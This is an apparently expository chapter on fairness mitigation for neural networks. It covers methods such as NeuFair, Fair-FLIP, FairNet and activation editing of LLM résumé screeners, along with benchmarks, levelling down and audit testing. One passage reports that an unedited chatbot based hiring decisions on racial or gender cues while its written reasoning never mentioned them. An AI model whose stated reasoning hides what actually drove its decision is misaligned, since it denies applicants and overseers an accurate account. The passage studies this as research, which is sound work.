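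- Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the gap between groups in a small batch of records. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use it where it could not use the gap itself.

In the third method, the network trains on its ordinary loss multiplied by

max{1, 1 + λ(|m| − ε + δ)},

where m is the critic's estimate, ε is the limit and δ is a safety margin. With λ = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, an estimated gap of 0.09 multiplies the loss by 1.5, and a gap below 0.04 leaves it unchanged.

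In tests on COMPAS, Adult, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and CelebA, fine-tuning generally did better than three methods that adjust only decisions. Savani and colleagues' comparison favoured fine-tuning because it optimised the score they used to judge the results. The tabular datasets had so few rows that it was hard to keep the gap under the limit for new records.

The result of a repair depends heavily on the network it starts from. Savani and colleagues trained the same network design ten times on the bank data, changing only the random starting weights. The standard deviation across runs was 0.2 percentage points for accuracy and 5.1 for the equal-opportunity gap. A team that reports one successful repair may have succeeded only because its starting network was easy to repair.

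The evaluation compared groups. It showed individual results only in an illustration with twelve CelebA photographs, where fine-tuning changed the estimated probability of a smile by up to 18 percentage points.

### Switching off neurons

A neuron is a small unit in a network that adds up weighted inputs. In *NeuFair*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024) look for a set of neurons whose removal narrows the equalised-odds gap. They cannot try every set, because their network for the Adult dataset has 256 hidden neurons and so about 10⁷⁷ possible sets.

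They search with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to reach a better one later. Each set has a cost, which is the gap it leaves on held-out records. If the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value, the cost rises by three times the original gap. (F1 combines the share of positives that the network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.) With an original gap of 0.10, a set that leaves a gap of 0.06 and an acceptable F1 costs 0.06, while one that leaves a gap of 0.02 but ruins F1 costs 0.32. The search then runs as follows:

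1. Switch off a random set of neurons.
2. Pick one neuron at random, switch it on or off, and compute the new cost.
3. Keep the change if the cost has not risen. If it has risen by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T).
4. Lower T, called the temperature, and repeat from step 2. After an hour, return the best set found.

If a change raises the value being minimized by 0.02, the search keeps it 67% of the time at T = 0.05 and 14% of the time at T = 0.01. The search therefore explores widely at first and becomes more selective as T falls. Checking all 43 million permitted sets on a small network took 60 hours. On that network, the one-hour search came within 0.1 percentage points of the smallest possible gap in all five runs.

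NeuFair needs access to the network's neurons and to held-out records that include outcomes and the protected attribute, but it doesn't need the original training data. Dasu and colleagues tested it on seven combinations of dataset and attribute, with ten networks for each. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, where the gap is the larger of the group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate.

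| Dataset and attribute | New records, before | New records, after | Records used in the search, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 11.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Adult, race | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Bank marketing, age | 14.7 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Credit default, sex | 9.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Medical benefits, race | 20.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

The reported improvement of "up to 69%" is the credit-default result, where the gap fell by about 6 percentage points. The other results range from a 59% reduction to a 16% increase. The increase came on COMPAS with sex as the attribute, where the gap started small and grew in five of the ten networks. The last column shows how misleading it would be to judge the repair on the records that guided the search.

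Switching off neurons also made the networks predict fewer positives. On the medical data, accuracy rose from 79% to 85% because most people in the data are negatives, while F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Both parts of the equalised-odds gap tend to shrink when positive predictions become rare in every group, so some of the improvement may come from finding fewer true positives. Dasu and colleagues measured fairness only by this gap, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

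Nor does it show how individuals fared. The networks take protected attributes as inputs, so an auditor could look for unfairness witnesses.

### Reweighting the inputs to the last layer

*Fair-FLIP* (Szandala, Ezzeddine and colleagues, 2025) changes only the final layer of a deepfake detector, a network that classifies pictures of faces as genuine or manipulated. The final layer produces this classification by weighting the features that earlier layers extracted. The method assumes that a feature whose average differs between ethnic groups mostly reflects ethnicity.

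The engineer runs a set of images through the network, averages each feature within each ethnic group, and computes the standard deviation of those averages. After rescaling, the steadiest feature has a variability v of 0 and the most variable one has a v of 1. Each weight w then becomes

w′ = w × (1 + α − v).

Szandala and colleagues chose α = 0.25, which increases the steadiest feature's weight by 25% and reduces the most variable one's by 75%. The method requires images labelled by ethnicity and access to the final layer's weights, but the finished detector can be used without ethnicity labels.

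Szandala and colleagues report a 30% improvement in the ratio of the lowest group's false positive rate to the highest group's, where 1 is parity. On 190,335 images covering six ethnic groups, this ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.67. The same ratio for true positive rates rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.1%.

The formula has two weaknesses. It averages genuine and fake images together, so if one group has more fakes in the sample, the features that best detect fakes will have different averages across groups, and the formula will give them less weight. It also always cuts the most variable feature by the same proportion, even in a network with hardly any gap between groups.

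An independent test found smaller gains. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, compared Fair-FLIP with their own method on two detectors, using 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Fair-FLIP reduced the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates from 0.216 to 0.206 on one detector and from 0.207 to 0.194 on the other. Accuracy fell for 3 of the 14 groups on the first detector and 5 on the second.

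The total gap grew for one detector and shrank for the other on a type of forgery missing from the training data. Both detectors were already wrong more than half the time on these forgeries, so a change in the gap means little. Brown and Russell's count of groups is a useful check for levelling down, but neither team examined which individual decisions changed.

### Correcting only some inputs

The edits described so far apply to every input. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) adds small correction modules that switch on only for some inputs. A detector uses the activations in the network's inner layers to estimate the probability that an input belongs to a minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the modules adjust the network's weights for that input.

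The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, whereas a correction of rank 8 has only 12,288. Training compares three examples at a time: a minority example a, a majority example p with the same true label, and a contrasting example n. The loss is

max{0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin},

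where D is the distance between two examples' inner representations. Reducing it moves the minority example towards the majority example with the same label and away from the contrasting one.

Zhou and colleagues also work out when the correction preserves overall accuracy. If the minority's share of the data is p, the requirement is

(detector's true positive rate) / (detector's false positive rate) ≥ (1 − p)/p × (majority's loss) / (minority's gain).

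Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the data, and applying the correction to everyone would raise the minority's accuracy by 10 percentage points and lower the majority's by 2. To avoid reducing overall accuracy, the detector must flag minority members at least 1.8 times as often, per person, as majority members. This calculation assumes that the people it flags are typical of their group.

The method needs the network's weights and labelled training data. It works best when every record has a group label, but it can also work with labels for only some records. If there are no group labels, it treats unusual inputs as the minority. On CelebA, the network predicted whether a person was male, and blond hair was used as a stand-in for a protected attribute. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 77.9% to 88.2% with full group labels, 86.5% with partial labels and 82.3% with none. Overall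 accuracy stayed at about 96%. Removing the detector, so that the correction applied to everyone, lowered overall accuracy by nearly 2 points but made the groups slightly more equal.

Results for blond hair are weak evidence of how the method handles race or gender. Zhou and colleagues tested it for race and gender only on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, correcting first for race and then for gender. With the language model BERT, the equalised-odds gap fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the same procedure widened the demographic-parity gap for gender from 7.4 to 12.9 points.

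The tests checked fairness between groups but not between similar individuals, although the on-off switch can send two nearly identical people through different versions of the network. The system also treats people differently according to their inferred group, which may raise the same legal objections as separate cut-offs for each group.

### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Editing language models began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that these lists reproduce gender stereotypes. They identified a gender direction g from pairs such as "he" and "she", and removed it from words that should be neutral:

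w′ = w − (w · g)g.

Here w is the word's list of numbers, g has length 1, and w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. After the edit, w · g is zero for "nurse". The method needs only the embeddings and lists of gendered words.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information survives the edit. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the edit and used an algorithm to sort the edited versions into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%.

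The gender direction can therefore measure the association, but removing the direction does not remove the association. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program screening résumés could still learn to prefer men through words with stereotypical associations. They tested only the embeddings, not decisions made with them.

Later methods remove more than one direction. In *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) splits a language model's representation of a text into several concepts, ranks them by how much they help predict a sensitive attribute, and removes the highest-ranked ones.

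### Editing models that screen job applicants

Modern language models compute a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every word or word fragment they read. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited these activations in models that decide which job applicants to interview.

They first showed that instructions alone did not reliably prevent discrimination. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple test, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four open models. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap to as much as 11 points. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet,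 had gaps of up to 12 points in similar tests. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

To find a race direction at a given layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, took the difference, and divided each number by its usual spread. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

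where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 3 and 1 along this direction, b is 2, and an applicant at 2.6 moves to 2. They applied this to race and gender at every layer and for every word. Setting the value to zero instead made some models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and typically to below 1. It also worked when the résumé's only racial cue was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from artificial texts that signalled race in other ways. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias and generalized poorly to differently worded prompts.

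This method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a vendor's service. It needs example texts labelled by race and gender, but not hiring outcomes. The evaluation also lacked hiring outcomes, so it cannot show whether equally capable candidates from each group had the same chance.

Testing the same résumé under two names is close to searching for unfairness witnesses, but comparing average rates can miss them. If 6 of 100 résumés win an interview only with a Black name and 6 others only with a White name, the gap is zero despite the 12 witnesses. Karvonen and Marks examined individual reversals for the unedited Claude 4 Sonnet and found 63 résumés for which the decision depended on the demographic signal. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Their headline results for the edited models are differences in average rates.

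### Unfairness outside the edited directions

Editing a network to reduce race and gender gaps may leave gaps for other attributes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models on 177 occupations and found that they favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the later training that makes a model more helpful and better behaved, had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired.

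The favoured group also changes between versions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared responses to more than 24,000 paired job postings for each of 14 models. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Moving everyone to a midpoint does not depend on which group the model favours, but the employer still has to find the directions and measure the gaps again for each new model.

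Bias may also affect hiring decisions through qualities that an employer legitimately wants, such as expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal direction for expertise, and moving activations along it changed hiring decisions in every model tested. If a model represents equally qualified groups as having different levels of expertise, removing the race direction may not correct the difference, and removing the expertise direction would discard information the employer needs.

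*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test for credit decisions. The test takes the average difference between two groups' activations, adds a multiple of it to each applicant's activations, and records the share of decisions that change. A lender could run it before and after editing a network to see whether the network's decisions had become less sensitive to group membership. But the largest multiple is 40, which may push activations far beyond anything a real applicant would produce.

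In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) try to edit a network so that its prediction for each individual would be the same if that person had belonged to another group. For each record, a language model writes a version with the protected attribute changed, along with any other features it predicts would have changed as a result. The researchers copy activations from one version's run into the other's to find which layers carry the attribute's influence, then adjust the activations in those layers. They report fairer predictions in this sense on several tasks, using a network designed for tabular data. The result depends on the language model's estimates of how each person's life would have differed, which nobody can check by observation.

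## Judging how far mitigation closes the gap between groups, and at what cost

People who develop a mitigation method usually test it themselves, on datasets and fairness measures they choose. Studies that test many methods under the same conditions give a better idea of what to expect, although they use only a few standard datasets and leave out many methods.

### Thirteen methods on image classifiers

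Yang and colleagues applied 13 methods to the same network design and repeated each experiment ten times. In the first of four tasks, the network had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. In the next two, it had to recognise gender in UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, with age and then race as the protected attribute. In the fourth, it had to name the objects in CIFAR-10S, where being in colour or in grey stands in for a protected attribute. The table shows the equalised-odds gap that six of the methods left, in percentage points. This gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

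| Method | CelebA, gender | UTKFace, age | UTKFace, race | CIFAR-10S, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling (pre-processing) | 4.8 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Bias mimicking (pre-processing) | 24.7 | 31.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Separate output heads (in-processing) | 20.7 | 81.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Fair fine-tuning of the last layer (in-processing) | 12.7 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial training (in-processing) | 49.5 | 86.3 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
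| Image perturbation (post-processing) | 52.4 | 73.4 | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Undersampling discards training pictures until every combination of group and label is equally common. Bias mimicking trains on resampled versions of the data in which every label has the same mix of groups. Image perturbation does not change the network but alters each picture to hide the person's group.

No method did best on every task. Separate heads left the smallest gap of all 13 methods on the last two tasks, but on UTKFace with age they left a gap three times as large as undersampling did. A team therefore cannot assume that the top method in a published ranking will also do best on its own data.

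Post-processing did worst as a category, and its three methods left the three largest gaps on CelebA. On the other three tasks, the worst single method was adversarial training. Yang and colleagues suspect that both did badly because hiding the protected attribute also hides features the network needs. All three post-processing methods altered the pictures instead of setting a threshold for each group, so their results are not evidence against group thresholds. The comparison also did not include an unmitigated network, so it can rank the methods but cannot show how much of the original gap each one closed.

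Yang and colleagues found that their five fairness measures were all positively correlated, and conclude that a method that does well on one tends to do well on the others. This holds on average but not in every case. On CelebA, image perturbation left the third-smallest demographic-parity gap of the 13 methods but the third-largest equalised-odds gap.

Bias mimicking gave the most accurate networks on almost every task, and Yang and colleagues rate it the best compromise. Post-processing can take longer than training a new network, despite its reputation for needing little compute. On CelebA, fitting the image perturbation took four hours on top of training the base model, while training a network with separate heads from scratch took 40 minutes. The order reversed on CIFAR-10S, where the perturbation took 12 minutes and the separate heads took nearly four hours.

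### Benchmarks of training methods, and datasets too noisy to use

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, all on in-processing methods. The HSIC penalty performed best overall, mainly because of its results on tabular data, and did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing was unstable. Adversarial training also did poorly in the study by Yang and colleagues, which used largely different datasets and code, so the two studies together are fairly good evidence that it is a risky first choice.

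They also checked whether the usual test datasets contain a stable gap to correct, by training ordinary networks ten times on each dataset with a new random split each time. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the parity gap averaged 16.7 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.7. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 loan applicants, the parity gap averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, and the equalised-odds gap averaged 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6.

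That last figure makes German Credit nearly useless for judging a method on equalised odds. If someone trains the same base model on two independent splits, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a 10-point improvement reported from one run may be due entirely to the split. Han and colleagues advise against using German Credit and several other datasets for this purpose, some because the gap is unstable and others because there is hardly any gap.

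### Combining two kinds of mitigation

Combining training methods with output adjustments might close more of the gap than either does alone, and Yang and colleagues recommend trying combinations. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who had derived the most accurate fair rule for decisions with several possible outcomes, tested this with their own two methods. They trained a network under a fairness constraint until its gap fell below a set level, such as 0.1, and then adjusted its outputs to shrink the gap further. They tried two levels on each of two datasets, one of Brazilian exam results and one of US incomes.

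The combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its balance of accuracy and fairness usually lay between theirs. Zhang and colleagues say this is because adjusting outputs does not correct what the network has learned internally. Their theory suggests the simpler reason that both methods approach the highest accuracy any classifier can reach at a given level of fairness, so a method already close to that limit can gain little from being combined with the other.

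The experiment tested two methods based on the same theory, so combining methods that fix different problems may still help, such as collecting more data about a small group and then setting thresholds. Given the result, though, a team should test a combination against each of its parts before adopting both.

### One threshold method across eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests one method, ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations on subjects including reoffending, income, bar exams, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school grades. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, not neural networks, but the results are still informative because thresholds can be applied to any model's scores.

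When the target was demographic parity, the tool narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Two of the evaluations use the same law-school data. If we count those data only once, the 9 of 14 becomes 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which evaluation we drop.

All five exceptions among the large gaps disappeared under one of two checks. Four came from tiny groups in COMPAS and in Folktables, a set of US census records. Of the 20,000 people in the Folktables test data, five were in the Alaska Native category and 25 in a combined American Indian and Alaska Native one. With these groups included, the gap for the boosted trees seemed to grow from 0.30 to 0.37, but it shrank from 0.30 to 0.08 among groups with at least 30 people. The fifth exception, the random forest for student grades described earlier, reversed when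 the thresholds came from held-out records.

The evidence that thresholds harm nearly fair models is weaker. Two of the three cases come from the farm loans, where the groups were types of business rather than people with a protected attribute. In the third, the gap rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. Random variation would also tend to produce this pattern, because a gap cannot be negative. When the true gap is close to zero, almost any random disturbance makes the measured gap larger. A team should measure the base model's gap before applying thresholds, because if that gap is smaller than the variation between runs, thresholds have nothing reliable to correct.

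On one version of the law-school data, mitigation removed 96% to 97% of the parity gap in all three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for the boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest. Part of this loss is unrelated to fairness, because the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positives and on negatives), while the base models used an ordinary cut-off. The study did not include a base model with a cut-off chosen for balanced accuracy, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

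The consumer loans show that a single ratio can be misleading. Before adjustment, the boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% overall to about 40% in every quarter, twice the true rate. A lender acting on those predictions would have achieved parity by refusing far more people at every income level.

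### Levelling down in the loan example

In the first example, the lender's base model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group A, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 in group B. The lender could satisfy equalised odds in very different ways, by raising group B's rates to A's, lowering group A's rates to B's, or tossing a coin for every applicant.

| | Creditworthy applicants approved (A, B) | Applicants approved who would default (A, B) | Gap in true positive rate | Overall accuracy |
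|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48, 24 | 8, 6 | 0.2 | 79% |
| B raised to A's rates | 48, 32 | 8, 12 | 0 | 80% |
| A lowered to B's rates | 36, 24 | 4, 6 | 0 | 75% |
| Coin toss for everyone | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0 | 50% |

The last three rows all get a perfect equalised-odds score. Raising group B requires network scores that separate B's good and bad risks well enough, and lowering A to exactly B's rates also requires scores. A lender with only yes/no decisions can do neither and has to use the lottery described earlier, which has 73% accuracy.

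Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, but a lender may not. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the base model makes a profit equal to the earnings from 16 repaid loans. Raising group B reduces that profit to 0, while lowering group A increases it to 20. This lender would earn more by levelling down than by doing nothing, even though 12 creditworthy people in group A would lose their loans and nobody in group B would gain one. A lender told to close the gap at the lowest cost would therefore level down.

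A simple sum shows how a gap closed:

reduction in the gap = rise in the worse-off group's rate + fall in the better-off group's rate.

In the earlier lottery, group B's true positive rate rose from 0.6 to 0.625 and group A's fell from 0.8 to 0.625. So 0.025 of the 0.2 reduction in the gap came from helping group B, and 0.175 came from levelling down group A.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

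In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many mitigation methods for image classifiers make both groups worse off. They trained networks on CelebA to recognise 13 features, such as smiling or glasses, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives percentages before and after mitigation, averaged over the 13 features. The figures before mitigation differ because the methods used different base models.

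| Method | Gap in true positive rate | Worse-off group's true positive rate | Better-off group's true positive rate | Lowest group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| FairMixup | 8.0 → 3.6 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 91.4 → 86.4 |
| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Separate output heads | 15.2 → 9.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

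The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, but the true positive rate fell by 9 points for the worse-off group and by nearly 18 for the better-off group. Reporting only the gap and the overall accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 91.1%, would make the penalty look like a success. FairMixup, which penalises changes in the network's output along a path of blended examples from one group to the other, lowered both groups' true positive rates by about 30 points.

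The other two rows are less bleak than the paper's general conclusion. Reweighting raised the worse-off group's true positive rate, and separate heads raised both groups'. Zietlow and colleagues still count these as levelling down because the lowest group accuracy fell. They prefer accuracy because a classifier can raise its true positive rate by predicting the positive class more often. That concern is fair, but which rate matters depends on the decision. The chance of approval matters most to a creditworthy applicant, so a method that raises it in both groups has helped such applicants even if the lender makes more mistakes overall.

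Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A group's error on new data has three parts. Noise, N, comes from labels that no model could predict. Bias, B, comes from systematic limits of the model. Variance, V, comes from the accidents of the particular training sample. The gap in error between the groups is therefore

|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

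A simple model trained on noisy records has large N and B, which show up in the training data, so a penalty can act on them. Image datasets usually have one label per picture, and a large network can learn every label, so N and B almost vanish. The remaining term, |V_A − V_B|, appears only on new pictures, so a penalty computed on the training data has no gap to reduce, as in the memorising networks described earlier.

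The gap on new data still shrank, and Zietlow and colleagues suggest this was because the networks got worse. Random decisions satisfy equalised odds, so anything that makes a network's decisions more random also makes it look fairer. If the lender decided half its applications by coin toss instead of using the network, the true positive rates would move from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.65 and 0.55. The gap would halve, and accuracy would fall from 79% to 64.5%. The idea that fairness penalties work by adding noise is a conjecture, but the falling rates in both groups are what we would expect if it were true.

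Their remedy is to improve how well the network handles new data from the worse-off group, ideally by collecting more of it, but in their experiments they generated synthetic pictures instead. This raised the lowest group accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.4%, while the gap in true positive rates widened from 12.5 to 14.3 points. Helping the worse-off group and closing the gap can therefore be different goals.

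### Whether levelling down is ever justified

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default. Measuring fairness only by the difference between groups treats equality as valuable even when nobody benefits from it. Philosophers have long debated whether levelling down, which makes some people worse off and no one better off, can be better in any respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise researchers who level down for rarely measuring, reporting or justifying the harm, but they do not claim that levelling down is always wrong.

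They propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates. The lender might require a true positive rate of at least 0.8 in every group. Group A already meets that, so the lender can comply only by approving more of the creditworthy applicants in group B, not by withdrawing loans from group A.

Helping the worse-off group still has drawbacks under a minimum rate. In the loan example, even if B's scores are good enough, raising its rate to 0.8 means six more loans to people in group B who will default. With poor scores the number is much higher. Not every organisation can level up, either. If a lender has money for only 86 loans, or a university has a fixed number of places, each additional approval in one group means a refusal somewhere else. Levelling down in the strict sense, where someone loses and nobody gains, is easier to condemn than transferring places between groups, but the better-off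 group's rate can fall in either case.

### Tabular data: a transfer more than a loss

Most decisions about loans, jobs and benefits rely on tabular data rather than images. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether levelling down also occurs in such data. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks drawn from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and a survey of medical care. Each task used one of four kinds of model, including a neural network with five hidden layers. They repeated every experiment 20 times with new random splits.

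Thirty-two of the tasks had one protected attribute, which gives 256 combinations of method and task. The worse-off group's rate of favourable decisions rose significantly in 164 combinations and fell in 8. The better-off group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. True positive rates followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which is a little too strong because the gains and losses need not cancel, but the result clearly differs from one where everybody loses.

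The averages over the 32 tasks show how the methods differ.

| Method | Better-off group's true positive rate | Worse-off group's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Reweighting | 0.646 | 0.661 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.654 | 0.649 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 0.660 | 0.631 |
| FairSMOTE | 0.669 | 0.687 |

FairSMOTE, which adds synthetic records for under-represented groups and removes records with suspect labels, helped the worse-off group most. About 70% of its effect on the average gap came from raising that group's rate, compared with under 40% for equalised-odds post-processing. Post-processing also raised the worse-off group's false positive rate by 5.7 points, more than twice the rise in its true positive rate. Chen and colleagues point out that a false positive can count as a benefit because the person gets the favourable decision. That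 may be true for a defendant whom a court releases, but it is doubtful for a borrower who then defaults.

Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast with image classifiers to how closely the models fitted their training data. Their models still made errors on 9% of the training records on average, so the fairness methods could move errors from one group to the other, and the effects on the training data carried over to new data. This supports Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. But the counts pool four kinds of model, only one of which is a neural network, and a larger network that memorised its training records might behave more like the image classifiers. Whoever trains the network can check its training error, which is a better guide to how it will behave than whether the data are tables or images.

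Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the better-off group's losses. MirrorFair trains one model on the original records and another on copies with the protected attribute changed, then blends their predictions. They used it only for the worse-off group and kept the base model's decisions for everyone else. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this gave the better-off group a higher rate of favourable decisions in 19 of the 32 tasks, with almost no change for the worse-off group and similar accuracy. However, it also widened the parity gap in 16 tasks and produced about one more favourable decision per hundred people. Choosing the decision procedure by group carries the same legal risks as using separate thresholds.

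### How to measure and report the result

A report on a mitigation should show readers who gained, who lost and how much of the change could be due to chance. The following steps are enough for most group comparisons.

1. Divide the data into three parts before training. Use the first to train the networks, the second to choose penalty weights, thresholds and stopping points, and the third only for the final measurement.
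2. Train the base model as carefully as the mitigated one. If the mitigated network's threshold maximises balanced accuracy, or reflects the cost of a default, choose the base model's threshold in the same way. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of mitigation with a change of goal.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with at least ten random seeds, using the same splits and seeds for both networks, and report the average change and its spread. If the reduction in the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, ten runs pin down the average to within 3 or 4 points. Reporting the best run is misleading, because the best of ten runs can look good by luck.
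4. For each group, give the number of people, the approval rate, the true and false positive rates and the accuracy, before and after. Then split the reduction in the gap into the worse-off group's rise and the better-off group's fall. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error of the group it serves worst, which belongs in the same table.
5. Set a minimum group size before looking at the results. Thirty people is a common floor, but a rate of 50% measured on 30 people is still uncertain by 18 percentage points either way. For a true positive rate, the relevant number is the group's creditworthy members, not all its applicants. List smaller groups separately with their counts, so that they neither decide the headline figure nor vanish from the report.
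6. Report at least one fairness measure that the mitigation did not target, and state exactly how each gap was calculated.

Running more seeds shows how much the result depends on randomness in training, but it does not make up for a small test set. If every run is tested on the same 40 creditworthy people from group B, whatever is unusual about those 40 affects every run. Drawing new splits, as Han and colleagues did, helps somewhat, and collecting more records helps more.

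In the loan example, the row for group B would show that the lottery raised the approval rate among its 100 applicants from 30% to 34%, the true positive rate from 0.6 to 0.625, and the false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.156, while accuracy fell from 78% to 76%. Listing the fall in group A's true positive rate, from 0.8 to 0.625, beside this row would make it clear that group B gained little.

The gap can also widen again after deployment, when the applicants change or someone retrains the network. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes keeping a running total to detect this. Each month, the lender adds the amount by which the parity gap exceeds 0.11 (a tolerance of 0.1 plus a margin of 0.01) and investigates once the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 a month and triggers the alarm in the fourth month, while a single month at 0.15 does not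 trigger it. The evidence so far comes only from simulated changes. In those simulations, 9 of the 21 adjusted models triggered the alarm within two steps of deployment because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1.

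## Searching for people the mitigated network still treats differently

A network with equal approval rates across groups can still have unfairness witnesses, people for whom the decision changes when only their protected attribute changes. An auditor has to search for them directly by changing that attribute and checking the decision.

### Changing only the protected attribute

Write p for a person's protected attributes, n for all their other features, and C for the decision. Two versions of a person are an unfairness witness if

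p ≠ p′ and C(p, n) ≠ C(p′, n).

The test doesn't require knowing who repaid, so an auditor can run it on new or invented applicants. But it has to cover the whole decision procedure, not just the network. With the earlier cut-offs of 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, a quarter of each group scores between the two and would get the opposite decision in the other group. If the score ignores group membership, an auditor who tested only the network's scores would find none of these people.

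The simplest search is random sampling. The auditor draws people at random, changes each person's protected attribute, and reports the share whose decision changes. This estimates how common the problem is but easily misses rare cases. If one swap in 100,000 changes a decision, 10,000 swaps will miss every such case about 90% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300,000 swaps for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

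### Following the gradient towards the threshold

Random sampling mostly picks people far from the approval threshold, whose decisions rarely depend on sex or race. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) that searches near the threshold instead. It uses the gradient with respect to a person's features, which measures how the network's output would respond to a small change in each one.

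The search starts from a real record and has two phases. The global phase looks for a varied set of first cases:

1. Make copies of the record with every other value of the protected attribute, and keep the copy whose output differs most from the original's.
2. Compute the gradient for both records, and find the features that would push both outputs in the same direction.
3. Change each of those features by one step, identically in both records, to move the pair towards the threshold.
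4. Stop if the two decisions now differ. Otherwise repeat, up to ten times.

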